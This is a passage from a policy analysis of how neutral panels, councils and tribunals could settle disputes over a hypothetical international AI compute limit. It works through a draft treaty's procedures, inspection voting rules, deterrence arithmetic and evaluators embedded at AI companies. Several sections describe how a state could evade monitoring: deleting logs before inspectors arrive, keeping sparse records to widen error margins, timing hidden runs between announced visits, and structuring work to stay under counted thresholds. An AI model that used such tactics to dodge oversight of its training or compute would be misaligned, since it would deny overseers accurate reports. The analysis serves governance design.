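A yes-or-no verdict makes it clear whether the agreed consequences apply. But if the panel requires a 50% likelihood to find a violation, "no violation" covers both a run that is 1% likely to be a violation and one that is 49% likely. A and other governments would want to know the difference. A yes-or-no verdict may also tempt officials to ignore evidence of a violation. New Paradigms Forum's *Challenges of Knowing and Not Knowing* cites a warning from David Kay, a former UN chief weapons inspector in Iraq, that leaders have an incentive to do this when admitting the violation would force them into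 difficult decisions.

The panel could publish a probability instead. That would preserve the most information, but a figure such as 81% can look more exact than it is. A panel that heard a handful of cases a decade could never show that its 80% findings were right four times out of five. The panel could avoid choosing a starting probability by publishing only the likelihood ratio. Each government would combine the ratio with its own prior belief, so if A distrusted B enough, it could treat almost any alarm as conclusive.

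A short scale, such as "established", "probable", "not resolved" and "not supported", is easier to defend. But B may be content to remain "not resolved" for years, while A may tell its public that the phrase means "guilty". The agreement should therefore attach a next step and a deadline to any "not resolved" finding. For example, it could require a focused investigation within 60 days, after which continued refusal of access would itself be a breach.

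The panel could also grade each part of a case separately. For the example run, it might find it established that the chips performed 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations and probable that B used 5 × 10²³ of them for reinforcement learning, but leave unresolved whether the rest of the undeclared work produced synthetic data or served customers. If the agreement had a separate ceiling of 10²³ FLOP for post-training, a finding of "probable" might be enough for the panel to order a pause but not to release A from its obligations.

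## Who decides, and by what procedure

A case about the example run could go before diplomats, engineers or judges. The choice affects whether the body can rule despite B's objections, which of the disputed questions it may answer, and whether it decides before B's training run ends.

### Five designs

| Design | Who appoints its members | Who can block a case | What it may decide | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
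| Joint commission of the parties | Each party appoints its own delegation | Either party | Whatever both delegations accept | No outside deadline |
| Political council | Member states send representatives | Depends on the voting rule | Inspections, breaches and penalties | Days, if the treaty sets deadlines |
| Technical agency | A director, whom states usually choose | The states that oversee it, if they have a veto | Facts, and sometimes licences or pauses | Hours or days, if its staff are already on site |
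| Single neutral expert | The parties jointly, or an outsider if they disagree | A party that rejects every name, unless an outsider can appoint | A defined technical question | Weeks or months |
| Arbitral tribunal or court | The parties help choose arbitrators; a court's judges are already in office | A state that has not consented to its authority | Facts and interpretation, sometimes gaps | Months or years |

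The United States and the Soviet Union used a joint commission for their 1972 treaty on missile defences. Each side sent a delegation, and neither could outvote the other. A body like this is a standing negotiation, because it cannot find a party in breach unless that party's own delegates agree.

A single engineer is well suited to deciding whether B's chips ran at 35% or 50% utilisation, but has no special authority on whether synthetic data counts as "training". The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 between India and Pakistan separates these two kinds of question. A joint commission first tries to resolve every question. If it fails, listed technical questions can go to a neutral engineer, and other disputes to a seven-member court of arbitration. A and B could copy this, though they might then argue about which body should hear a case.

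The Indus treaty also prevents a party from blocking a case by rejecting every candidate. If the two governments cannot agree on an engineer within a month, an outside appointer, by default the World Bank, chooses one. But the example run also lasts a month, so A and B would do better to choose their expert when they sign.

### A complaint under the MIRI draft

The most detailed procedure for an AI agreement comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants states to halt progress towards superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) offer a full treaty text as an illustration and acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those between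 10²² and 10²⁴. An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would oversee a technical body led by a Director-General.

Under Articles X and XI, a complaint by A against B would proceed as follows:

1. A notifies B of its concern and informs the Council and the Director-General.
2. B acknowledges the notice within 36 hours and provides clarification within 5 days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows up to 10 days for clarification, but Scher and colleagues chose a shorter period because digital developments spread quickly.
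3. If this does not resolve the matter, A may ask the Council to help adjudicate it. The Council can have the technical body compile documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution.
4. A may also request a challenge inspection, which the Council must approve by consensus. B then has to admit the inspectors within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and inspect people and vehicles that leave it.
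5. Inspectors whom both A and B have approved visit the site and tell the Council only what bears on the agreement. The Council can send at most 20 such inspections a year to any one country, unless it changes the limit.
6. If the Council determines that B broke the agreement, it can require more monitoring, make B give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware.

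These deadlines bind only B. The Council has no deadline for approving an inspection or ruling on a breach. The 24 hours before inspectors enter would be too short for B to smuggle out 8,000 chips past officials who search vehicles, but would give it plenty of time to delete the logs.

### When the accused sits on the council

Article III requires consensus for all "proactive" decisions of the Council, which presumably include findings that someone broke the agreement. Whether the procedure amounts to third-party adjudication therefore depends on who accuses whom.

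The Council can find a country in breach only if both of its members, the United States and China, agree. If India complains about Brazil, two outsiders decide, which is adjudication by a political council. If the United States complains about Brazil, the accuser has one of the two votes, but a finding of breach still requires China's agreement. If the United States complains about China, China would have to vote against itself. Scher and colleagues describe the Council's role as adjudicating concerns, but in this last case it is a joint commission with deadlines, since its only members are the accuser and the accused. The draft thus provides third-party adjudication for most pairs of countries, but not for the two leading AI powers. The Council can admit more members, but under a consensus rule each new member would also have a veto.

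When the two powers deadlock, the consensus rule favors a state that hides its runs over one that declares them. Before a declared run above 10²² FLOP can start, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing, and if they disagree, the run does not go ahead. But if the two governments disagree about a suspected hidden run, no inspection takes place.

The draft gives three reasons for this design. First, no agreement is viable without both countries, so the decision-making should reflect their power. Second, AI changes quickly, so few parties should have to agree before the rules can change. Third, each of the two countries will probably insist on verifying the other's compliance for itself. The technical body must therefore pass everything it receives to both governments, unfiltered. According to the draft, this gives each side the assurance it needs while limiting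 its autonomy as little as possible.

These are good reasons for two rivals to sign, but the draft has no neutral way to settle a disagreement between them. The fallback is Article XII, which lets any state with "credible evidence" of prohibited development take Protective Actions. The state must normally try sanctions and similar measures first, and must publicly explain the action's purpose and targets. The Council reviews the action afterwards, but a Council member could veto a finding that its own strike was unjustified. Scher and colleagues hope the short deadlines will persuade states to wait for a ruling before they act, but accept that no agreement can force them to.

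The Director-General is probably the most independent figure in the draft. The Council appoints this official for four years and also decides on removal, so neither power could dismiss the Director-General alone. If delay would create a security risk, the Director-General can change the compute thresholds immediately for 30 days. But each Council member can veto the technical body's decisions, and the text does not make clear whether a member could do so during those 30 days. If A and B adopted the draft, they could strengthen it considerably by excluding the veto for that period.

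### How many votes an inspection needs

Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but did not copy its voting rule. Under the Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the 41-member Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. Members may do so only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention's scope. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision.

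Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, a state that wants an inspection needs the votes of at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's council. The council has 96 hours to decide.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the 2025 superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is closely related to the MIRI draft. It sets the same deadlines for complaints, but has a council of 15 that decides by simple majority. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats but no veto, and the other ten members are elected.

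| Text | Council members | Votes needed | Smallest group that can prevent an inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 41 | None in favour; 31 against stop it | 31 |
| Test-ban treaty | 51 | 30 in favour | 22 |
| If Anyone Builds It draft | 15 | 8 in favour | 8 |
| MIRI draft | 2 at first | 2 in favour | 1 |

Abstentions help the accuser under the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule and the accused under the rules of the test-ban treaty and the 15-member council. Suppose that A requests an inspection of B's data centre. A third of the council supports the request, a quarter opposes it, and the rest abstain to avoid offending either government. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule, the inspection goes ahead because the opponents fall far short of the 31 votes needed to block it. The request fails under the test-ban treaty's rule, with 17 votes in favour, and under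 the 15-member council's rule, with 5.

If inspections are almost automatic, A could request one to learn how B's engineers work. The Convention deals with this risk partly through "managed access", which lets the inspected state shield sensitive material unrelated to chemical weapons. A data centre would need something similar, such as the sealed facility described earlier.

Winning the vote may not be enough, because both AI drafts require inspectors whom the inspected state has approved. They provide for lists of approved inspectors, which should help if each state has to accept enough names before any dispute arises. Otherwise B could lose the vote 14 to 1 and still delay the inspection by objecting to the team.

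### Contesting a classification in the European Union

Under Article 52 of the EU's AI Act, a developer can contest the classification of its model as a systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue at the same time that its model is an exception and poses no such risk despite its size. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the classification stands.

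The company in the example run could use this procedure to argue that its model is unremarkable despite being trained with 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The procedure would help less in a dispute over whether synthetic data counts, because Article 52 addresses the risk of a model that has crossed the threshold, not how to count its compute. The company would have to raise that dispute separately with the Commission.

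The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its capabilities or its number of users. The developer can request a reassessment, but no sooner than six months after the decision, and only with detailed new reasons.

A scientific panel of independent experts can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for classification. For example, it could send one if it thought a developer had miscounted its compute. An alert can start a case, but the Commission decides the case and also selects the experts.

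To get a neutral decision, the developer can ask the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, to annul the Commission's decision. It has two months to do so and can later appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The Commission's decision normally stays in effect in the meantime, but the judges can suspend it. On complex technical questions, EU judges have traditionally left the Commission some discretion and looked for manifest errors, so they might not recount the FLOP themselves.

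No contested classification appears to have reached the courts. The Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, and cases at the General Court usually take more than a year.

### Proposals for a more independent decision-maker

Other proposals would give a technical body more authority than the MIRI draft does. In one of four versions of the scheme in *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023), a single auditor tests several developers' models. The developers agree in advance to pause if any model fails, so none of them could veto the pause after a bad result. But this is an arrangement between companies, and it concerns dangerous capabilities rather than compute.

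*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a comparable system for states. Above a compute threshold, an international network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits of models, security and company governance, and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. Most of these institutes are government bodies, and the paper's list of existing ones includes the United States but not China, so Beijing might not regard the network as neutral.

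The network would also have to assess B's AI model, which is harder than counting the operations B performed. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that researchers do not yet know how to make tests of AI models valid, reliable and comprehensive, and they cite the UK institute's statement that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. B could therefore dispute a pause by challenging the tests, and logs would not resolve that dispute.

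Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines a similar problem in deciding when to relax a compute limit. If states left the decision to an expert council, a government that weighed unemployment against the risk of rogue AI differently from the experts, or was more or less cautious, might see the council as a constraint on its sovereignty and refuse to join. Finke suggests that the council could instead judge whether researchers had solved problems that the states chose beforehand. A and B could narrow the question similarly by asking an expert only for the separate compute totals described earlier.

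### Embedded evaluators

In June 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The testers would find the facts. A government agency would then decide whether a model posed an unacceptable risk and could block or withdraw it, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft.

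In September he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. The analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that the evaluators would have employee-level access while a model was in training and could test whether it had crossed agreed risk thresholds. Zhao noted that this is a proposal, not US regulation. Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but China's rules do not give an independent evaluator a continuing role inside a company.

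On October 15, Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had started work in its offices, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. They can use roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk assessors, but they can't see some material, including customer data and exchanges with lawyers. METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly if it considers them excessive.

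Other evaluators have less freedom than METR. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes a three-level system with METR alone at the top. Evaluators at the middle level may publish without permission, while those at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's consent to do so.

How to pay for such work is unsettled. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

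METR's role is to monitor Anthropic and establish facts. It can publish an unwelcome conclusion, but nothing in the reported terms lets it order Anthropic to stop a training run, and no opposing party brings it a complaint to decide. Under a treaty, evaluators like METR could save a neutral body much time because they would already know how B had used its chips, but they would need permission to report it. Clubic notes that Anthropic treats some details of its training and computing power as commercial secrets, and a dispute over a compute limit would be about those details.

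### The example run against the clock

Suppose B's chips stay at 50% utilisation and all their operations count. The run then reaches the limit of 10²⁵ FLOP near the end of day 29. Before that, a neutral body could order a pause but could not find that B had exceeded the limit. After day 30, B has a finished model.

Suppose also that an engineer alerts A on day 10 and A complains the same day. The table compares the MIRI draft's procedure with that of a tribunal that follows the World Trade Organization's timetable for urgent cases, which trade negotiators designed with perishable goods in mind.

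| Stage | Council under the MIRI draft | Tribunal on the WTO's urgent timetable |
|---|---|---|
| A complains | Day 10 | Day 10 |
| Time for B's explanation or consultations ends | Day 15 | Day 30 |
| Next stage | Inspectors enter on day 16 at the earliest | Panel members are in place by about day 60 |
| Decision | No deadline | About day 150 |

The Council's procedure is fast enough if the Council approves the inspection immediately. Inspectors would then have nearly 13 days before the run crossed the limit, and A could gain a few more by requesting an inspection at once, since Article X does not require it to wait for B's clarification. If A did wait, it would have to complain by about day 22 to get inspectors in before the run crossed the limit. However, if B has a seat on the Council, it can halt the process on day 10 by withholding its consent.

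If B had accepted the tribunal's authority in advance, it could not stop the tribunal in this way, but the ruling would still come four months after the run ended. The 150-day estimate also leaves out any wait for the meeting that establishes the panel. Under the WTO's ordinary timetable, with 60 days for consultations and about six months for the panel's work, the ruling would come around day 280.

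B might even have left the agreement before the urgent ruling. Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, based partly on how quickly a country outside the agreement could build a large data centre. If B gave notice on the day of A's complaint, its withdrawal would take effect around day 130, though leaving a treaty does not normally cancel responsibility for an earlier breach. Under the MIRI draft, a departing state must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters.

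A standing tribunal could partly make up for its slowness by ordering a pause while it considered the case. If it ordered one on day 16, B would have to suspend the run for more than four months, over four times as long as the training itself. B's 8,000 chips cost roughly $250 million, based on the price Scher and colleagues give for comparable chips (about $500,000 for 16). B could use the chips to serve customers during the pause, so it would not lose their full value, but its model would reach the market months late. A tribunal that used this power would have to hear such cases much faster than trade panels do.

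Neither timetable would work with the MIRI draft's own limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. The example run would pass that limit on day 3, and B's clarification would not be due until day 5 even if A complained on the first day. Licensing runs before they start, as suggested earlier, would avoid this problem. Under the If Anyone Builds It draft, a developer declares a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance, and the run is approved if the agency does not respond within 30 days. The agency can extend this period as often as it likes, though states can appeal against excessive delays. But under A and B's agreement, a review like this would probably have cleared the example run, because B declared only the run's main phase, which is below that agreement's limit.

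## Whether a neutral ruling deters cheating and evasion

Under most of the procedures above, a ruling on the example run would arrive after B had finished its model. The ruling could still be useful if the prospect of one deterred B, or the next state in B's position, from exceeding the limit. That depends on what a violator gains, how likely it is to be found in violation, and what it would lose as a result.

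### The deterrence condition

Let G be B's gain from breaking the limit, and let S be what a finding would cost B, for example through sanctions. Let t be the probability that a violator faces a finding, and f the probability that a compliant party does. If B violates, it expects G − tS. If it complies, it expects −fS, because the panel may condemn it by mistake. B has no reason to violate when

G − tS ≤ −fS, which means (t − f)S ≥ G

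*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) traces this kind of calculation to the economist Gary Becker, who argued in 1968 that a rational offender weighs the gain from an offence against the chance of detection and the severity of the punishment. The term f matters because the panel can wrongly condemn B even if B complies. If the panel condemned violators and compliant parties equally often, t − f would be zero and no penalty would deter anyone.

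A neutral body could reduce the sanction needed to deter violations. Suppose, for illustration, that A notices 60% of violations and that other governments believe its accusations half the time, so t is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If f is 0.1, the sanction must be at least five times the gain. If governments instead accepted a panel's findings on 90% of the violations A noticed, t would rise to 0.54 and, with f unchanged, a sanction of about 2.3 times the gain would be enough.

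| Situation | t | f | Sanction needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's word alone | 0.30 | 0.10 | 5G |
| A's word alone, but A notices 90% of violations | 0.45 | 0.10 | 2.9G |
| Neutral panel | 0.54 | 0.10 | 2.3G |
| Neutral panel that makes fewer false findings | 0.54 | 0.02 | 1.9G |

A panel can affect how many sound and unsound accusations other governments accept. It cannot detect a hidden run unless the agreement gives it inspectors, and it has little direct control over S because governments impose the sanctions. Even if every violator faced a finding, an f of 0.1 would still require a sanction of 1.1G, so no panel could deter a state that can tolerate a penalty of that size.

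A panel can reduce G only if it acts early. If a finding also deprived B of its gain, B would keep G only with probability 1 − t, and the condition would become (t − f)S ≥ (1 − t)G. In the third row, the sanction needed would fall from 2.3G to about 1.05G. Pausing a run midway could deprive B of its gain, but ordering B to delete a finished model probably could not, because B might have kept a copy.

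Demanding more proof does not necessarily weaken deterrence. The test in the section on proof caught 90% of violations and flagged 10% of compliant runs. If one alarm is enough for a finding, t − f is 0.8. If the panel requires two independent alarms, t is 0.81 and f is 0.01, which also differ by 0.8. The panel would then deter violations equally well and condemn a tenth as many compliant states.

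### Why a heavier penalty may not reduce violations

If t is hard to raise, A and B could agree on a larger penalty S. But t depends partly on how often A inspects, and A may inspect less once the penalty is larger. Game theorists study this with inspection games, in which one player decides whether to violate and the other decides whether to inspect, each without knowing the other's choice.

Suppose B gains 1 from a violation and loses 5 if A catches it. An inspection costs A 1 and always exposes a violation, and exposing one is worth 10 to A. If A always inspected, B would comply. A would then be paying for nothing and would stop, and B would start violating again. No pair of fixed choices is stable, so both sides randomise, each at the rate that leaves the other indifferent:

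- B is indifferent when the chance of inspection times 5 equals 1, so A inspects 20% of the time.
- A is indifferent when the chance of a violation times 10 equals 1, so B violates 10% of the time.

If the penalty doubles to 10, A needs to inspect only 10% of the time to keep B indifferent, half as often as before. B still violates 10% of the time, because B's penalty doesn't affect A's payoffs.

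Agarwal and colleagues derive the same result for AI training, in a game where one model answers programming questions and another decides whether to check the answers. The rate of misbehaviour again depends on how burdensome checking is and how much the checker gains from catching it. They note that players who adjust gradually may not settle at these rates, so they change the rewards throughout training. A and B could hardly renegotiate their penalties that often.

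A neutral panel can reduce violations in this game by making inspections more worthwhile. If other governments believe A only half the time, exposing a violation is worth 5 to A on average, and B violates 20% of the time. If a panel leads them to believe A 90% of the time, exposing a violation is worth 9 on average, and B violates about 11% of the time.

A and B could also take the choice away from A by requiring an agency to inspect a random 25% of large runs, whatever it had found before. B's expected penalty would be 1.25, more than its gain, so B would always comply. Under this rule, a heavier penalty would be useful because it would allow a lower inspection rate. But an agency that deters every violation finds nothing year after year, and the governments that fund it will be tempted to cut its budget.

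### Gaming a known schedule

A fixed inspection rate works only if B cannot predict the dates. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a company that reports a figure between 0 and 1 to an auditor every half-year for six years, making 12 rounds. The auditor checks some of the rounds and flags a report if it differs from the truth by more than sampling error would explain. The benchmark is loosely modelled on European rules for large online platforms.

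The company has five tactics. It can report old figures, add 0.05 to every figure, pick the best of five defensible estimates, base bad reports on a smaller sample, or add 0.05 only in rounds when it knows the auditor will not check. The auditor has five policies. For three of the tactics, the table gives the average round in which the auditor first flagged the company, counting the opening round as 0.

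| Auditor's policy | Always adds 0.05 | Smaller sample | Honest only when checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 5.0 | Never | Never |
| Every third round | 2.0 | Never | Never |
| Four random rounds, announced in advance | 1.3 | Never | Never |
| Every third round, with a minimum sample size | 2.0 | 2.0 | Never |
| Extra checks after a suspicious result | 4.0 | Never | Never |

Shrinking the sample helps hide an exaggeration because it widens the auditor's margin of error. With 1,000 records the margin is about 0.03, so an exaggeration of 0.05 is detectable. With 100 records the margin is almost 0.10, which is too wide to detect the same exaggeration. Requiring a minimum sample size helps, unlike checking more often, but it also flags companies whose samples are small for innocent reasons.

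No policy in the table catches a company that knows the dates. Burnat and Davidson then kept the four random dates secret and replaced the company's tactic with two simple ones. The company either exaggerated in every round or guessed the dates and was honest on those. The auditor caught both tactics in all 30 simulations, after an average of 1.3 rounds for the first and 2.1 for the second.

B could use similar tactics against a compute limit. It could keep detailed logs for only a few of its chips, so that any estimate of utilisation had a wide margin of error, or schedule its undeclared work between announced visits. The agreement could counter the first tactic by making inadequate records a breach in themselves, and the second by keeping the dates of visits secret.

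The benchmark can't show that these measures would deter anyone, because neither side has anything to gain or lose in it. The company follows a fixed plan even after the auditor catches it, and the auditor always knows the true figure. All the data are synthetic, and Burnat and Davidson don't estimate how often real companies behave this way.

### Rulings as public signals

So far, the panel has mattered because other governments believe it more readily than they believe A. *Enforcing International Trade Agreements with Imperfect Private Monitoring* (Park 2009) explains why a panel could help even if it knows no more than A does. In the paper's model, two countries have promised to keep trade barriers low, but each can raise them secretly, for example through obscure regulations. Each country receives imperfect signals of what the other is doing, and neither sees the signals the other receives.

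Without a third party, a country that suspects another of cheating can punish it by openly imposing a tariff. But the accuser profits from the tariff at first, so it might also impose one when it suspects nothing. The temptation disappears only if a long tariff war follows every accusation and costs the accuser as much as it gained. Signals of cheating are imperfect, so some of these wars start when nobody has cheated. The countries respond by tolerating much suspicious behaviour.

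A third party that receives the same signals has no tariff revenue to gain and no reason to lie. The countries can therefore let it decide when punishment starts, and the punishment can be short and fall only on the suspected country. Because mistaken punishments do less harm, the countries can act on weaker suspicions, and both end up with lower trade barriers.

In Park's numerical comparison, the third party makes a large difference when signals are fairly accurate but can make almost none when they are noisy. In one version, where governments value the next period half as much as the present one, the shortest punishment is best if the chance of triggering it is below 25%. If that chance is above about 44%, the best available threat is a permanent tariff war.

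Governments would be at least as tempted to make false accusations under an AI agreement. A's natural response to a breach by B is to resume its own large training runs, which it may want to do anyway. If A announced that its intelligence services had caught B cheating, other governments could not tell whether B had cheated or A wanted an excuse to resume training. If a panel had good evidence, its ruling would help them tell, but it might add very little if a hidden run had left only faint traces.

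In *Courts, Compliance, and the Quest for Legitimacy in International Law*, Carrubba and Gabel (2013) also treat a court as a source of information, but for an agreement with many members. Complying is a heavier burden for each government in some years than in others, and only the government itself knows how heavy. Bringing a case to court draws the other members' attention to it. Third governments can file briefs for either side and see how hard the accused defends itself. They can then punish a government that broke the rules for gain and excuse one for which the burden of complying would have outweighed the benefit to the members as a whole.

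According to Carrubba and Gabel, a court would serve little purpose in an agreement between two states if only governments could bring complaints, because the two could do everything in ordinary meetings that they could do in court. In Park's model, a third party helps even with only two countries. The disagreement is about whether the two governments can believe what they tell each other. If country A gains from a false accusation and country B from a false denial, meetings will not replace a panel. But if only A would punish B, the panel's ability to persuade other countries does not help.

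### Violators that can afford to ignore a ruling

Neither model gives the neutral body any power of its own. Carrubba and Gabel find that a government obeys an adverse ruling only if it expects the other members to punish defiance and would rather obey than be punished. The court can therefore help the members do what they already want but cannot make them do more.

For A and B, deterrence depends on who besides A would act on a ruling. Suppose that deterring B requires a penalty of 2.3G after a finding, and that A alone can impose 1.5G. The ruling deters B only if other states, such as suppliers of chipmaking equipment, respond to it by adding at least 0.8G. If the violator is the United States, many of those states depend on it for trade or defence and might do nothing. The objection that strong states ignore rulings is therefore largely correct, but it applies to S, and strong states would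 be just as hard to deter without a panel.

Governments can obey most rulings and still leave most of their violations uncorrected, so the high compliance rate that supporters of international courts often cite can mean little. Carrubba and Gabel illustrate this with invented numbers. In their example, a government breaks the rules 90 times out of 100 and would obey a ruling in only five of those cases. Potential complainants expect this and drop 80 of the hopeless cases, so ten go to court. The judges want to avoid being ignored, so they find for the government in four of the five hopeless cases left. They rule against it in the other six, and it obeys five times. The government complies with 83% of the rulings against it, although 85 of its 90 violations go uncorrected.

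A real case of this kind may have occurred in 2003, when France bailed out the engineering company Alstom, a large employer, without first consulting the European Commission as EU law required. The Commission called the plan illegal but approved a revised version the following May, when the first round of support was nearly over. Nobody took France to court, and Carrubba and Gabel think the Commission may have feared that France would ignore the judgment. Because there was no ruling, the episode does not appear in statistics on compliance with rulings.

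Domestic politics can also lead a government to defy a ruling. In the conference paper *Dispute Settlement as Rule Clarification or Enforcement*, Sattler, Spilker and Bernauer (2010) examined WTO disputes that began between 1995 and 2006. After rulings in agricultural disputes, they counted 29 cases of compliance and 52 of non-compliance. In advanced manufacturing, where they expected less political pressure, they counted 34 cases of compliance and 11 of non-compliance. A government whose leading AI companies had staked their future on a training run would probably behave more like the governments in the agricultural disputes.

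### Staying just under the limit

A state that obeys the agreement may still look for a lawful way to get what the agreement was meant to prevent. This is avoidance rather than cheating, and a panel that applies the text as written cannot stop it. Such an act is no more likely to lead to a finding than any other lawful act, so t equals f in the deterrence condition and S has no effect.

The best-documented case in AI concerns chips. In October 2022 the United States began to require a licence to export chips to China if they reached both of two thresholds, one for computing speed and one for the rate at which a chip exchanges data with others. The data threshold was 600 gigabytes a second, which Nvidia's A100 chip reached exactly and its newer H100 exceeded, at 900. Nvidia responded with versions for China, the A800 and H800, that had a data rate of 400 gigabytes a second but kept the peak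 speed that matters for AI work. Because these chips were below the data threshold, Nvidia could sell them without a licence.

The slower connections were a handicap because chips in a large training run constantly exchange data, but engineers could work around them. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. In October 2023 the United States dropped the data-rate condition and brought both chips under the controls. Nvidia then designed the H20, which was much slower at calculation but had fast memory and stayed below the revised thresholds.

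A neutral body would have found no violation here. The US government could close the gap because it had written the rule alone, and doing so still took about a year. Under a treaty, B would have to agree to an amendment that ended its own advantage.

Staying below a limit is not always avoidance. If B stops a run at 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP because the limit is 10²⁵, it has complied with the agreement, even though its model is hardly safer than one trained with 1% more compute. But B would be avoiding the limit if it published its synthetic data solely because the European Commission's guidelines, which A and B had copied into their treaty, exclude the compute used to generate publicly accessible data. Publishing the data would lower the counted total without changing the model.

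### Bright lines and purpose clauses

A and B could add a clause that forbids arranging a training run to obtain the abilities of a prohibited model while keeping the counted compute below the limit. A panel would apply the clause afterwards by examining what B had done and why. The panel could then rule on tricks that nobody had foreseen when the treaty was signed, so developers could no longer rely on loopholes in the text.

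The panel would need some way to recognise such a trick. If it looked only at results, it would condemn any model that was unusually capable for its compute, even if the developer had found a more efficient way to train, as researchers keep doing. If the panel looked at intentions, it would need B's internal documents, and B would learn to write them carefully. The synthetic-data example is easier than most, because B could not point to any technical benefit from publishing.

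Uncertainty about the clause would also lead some developers that were trying to comply to abandon useful runs that the agreement allowed. With f at 0.1 and a sanction of 2.3G, a developer that starts a lawful run near the limit faces an expected loss of 0.23G, so it would gain nothing by starting a run worth less than that. If the vaguer rule doubled f to 0.2 while t stayed at 0.54, the sanction needed to deter violations would rise to 2.9G, and the expected loss on a lawful run would rise to about 0.59G.

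Unpredictable rules can be expensive, as Nvidia found with its H20 chip. In December 2023 the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a threshold and it still enabled AI work, she would control it the next day. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence, although Nvidia had designed it to comply with the published thresholds. The company warned of charges of up to $5.5 billion. By July the government had told Nvidia it would grant the licences.

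Developers would face less uncertainty if they could ask the panel for an opinion before a run, but they would have to reveal their plans. The panel could also apply each new interpretation only to later runs. This would protect honest developers from surprising rulings, but it would also let every trick work once. That may be enough in AI, because B would keep the model it had already trained.

Combining a numerical limit with a purpose clause seems better than using either alone. EU law already pairs its compute threshold with the Commission's power to designate smaller models. A and B could keep their numerical limit, apply the purpose clause only to runs above half that limit, and penalize only arrangements that have no plausible technical reason.

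### Whether most breaches are deliberate

All of this assumes that violators weigh the gains from cheating against the risks. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that they usually don't. They held that governments generally intend to keep their agreements, and that most breaches come from unclear wording, a lack of money or administrative capacity, or the time it takes to adapt. They favored clarifying the rules and helping governments that struggle to follow them, and saw sanctions as mostly a distraction. If they are right, a neutral body would be useful mainly for interpreting the agreement.

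George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that governments often comply because their agreements require little of them. They call an agreement deep if it requires states to act very differently from how they would have acted without it. States gain more by cheating on deep agreements, so these agreements need stronger enforcement. In the terms used here, a shallow agreement has a G close to zero, so even a trivial S is enough, and a good record under it doesn't show how states would behave if G were large.

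A compute limit set well above any run that A or B planned would be shallow, and both would comply for years without enforcement. A limit that stopped their leading companies from training the next generation of models would be deep, and G could be enormous. People who want a compute limit mostly want a deep one, so the reply by Downs and his co-authors applies especially to them.

Sattler and colleagues used the WTO disputes to test the two views. If disputes arise mainly from unclear rules, complex cases should go to a ruling and then end, because the ruling removes the doubt. If they arise mainly from domestic interests, politically sensitive cases should keep escalating after a ruling. Both the sensitive and the complex cases kept escalating, and they conclude that the clarification view is probably too optimistic.

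The test is suggestive but not decisive, because its measures are rough. It measures complexity by the type of trade barrier and the length of the panel's report, and political sensitivity largely by economic sector. A dispute can also easily be both complex and politically sensitive. European restrictions on genetically modified crops, for example, raised difficult scientific questions and had the support of a large political coalition.

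Settlements hide much of the evidence that might resolve the debate. Fjelstul and Carrubba assume in *The Politics of International Oversight* that states break agreements both by accident and on purpose. They point out that when a dispute ends in talks before trial, outsiders can find it very hard to tell whether the government corrected a mistake, gave up a deliberate violation or outlasted the complaint.

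A and B do not have to decide which view is right before they write their agreement, because B's conduct would often show which kind of breach it had committed. If B declared the example run in full and explained why it excluded synthetic data, but turned out to be wrong, the panel could correct the count and require B to use the corrected count from then on. If B hid the reinforcement learning and forged its logs, ambiguity would be a poor excuse, and the full sanction should apply. This would give a state with an honest doubt a good reason to disclose it. A state that planned to cheat might also disclose its plan and claim to have misread the rule, but it would have to do so before the run, while the panel could still order a pause.

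## What happened when technical disputes went to neutral bodies

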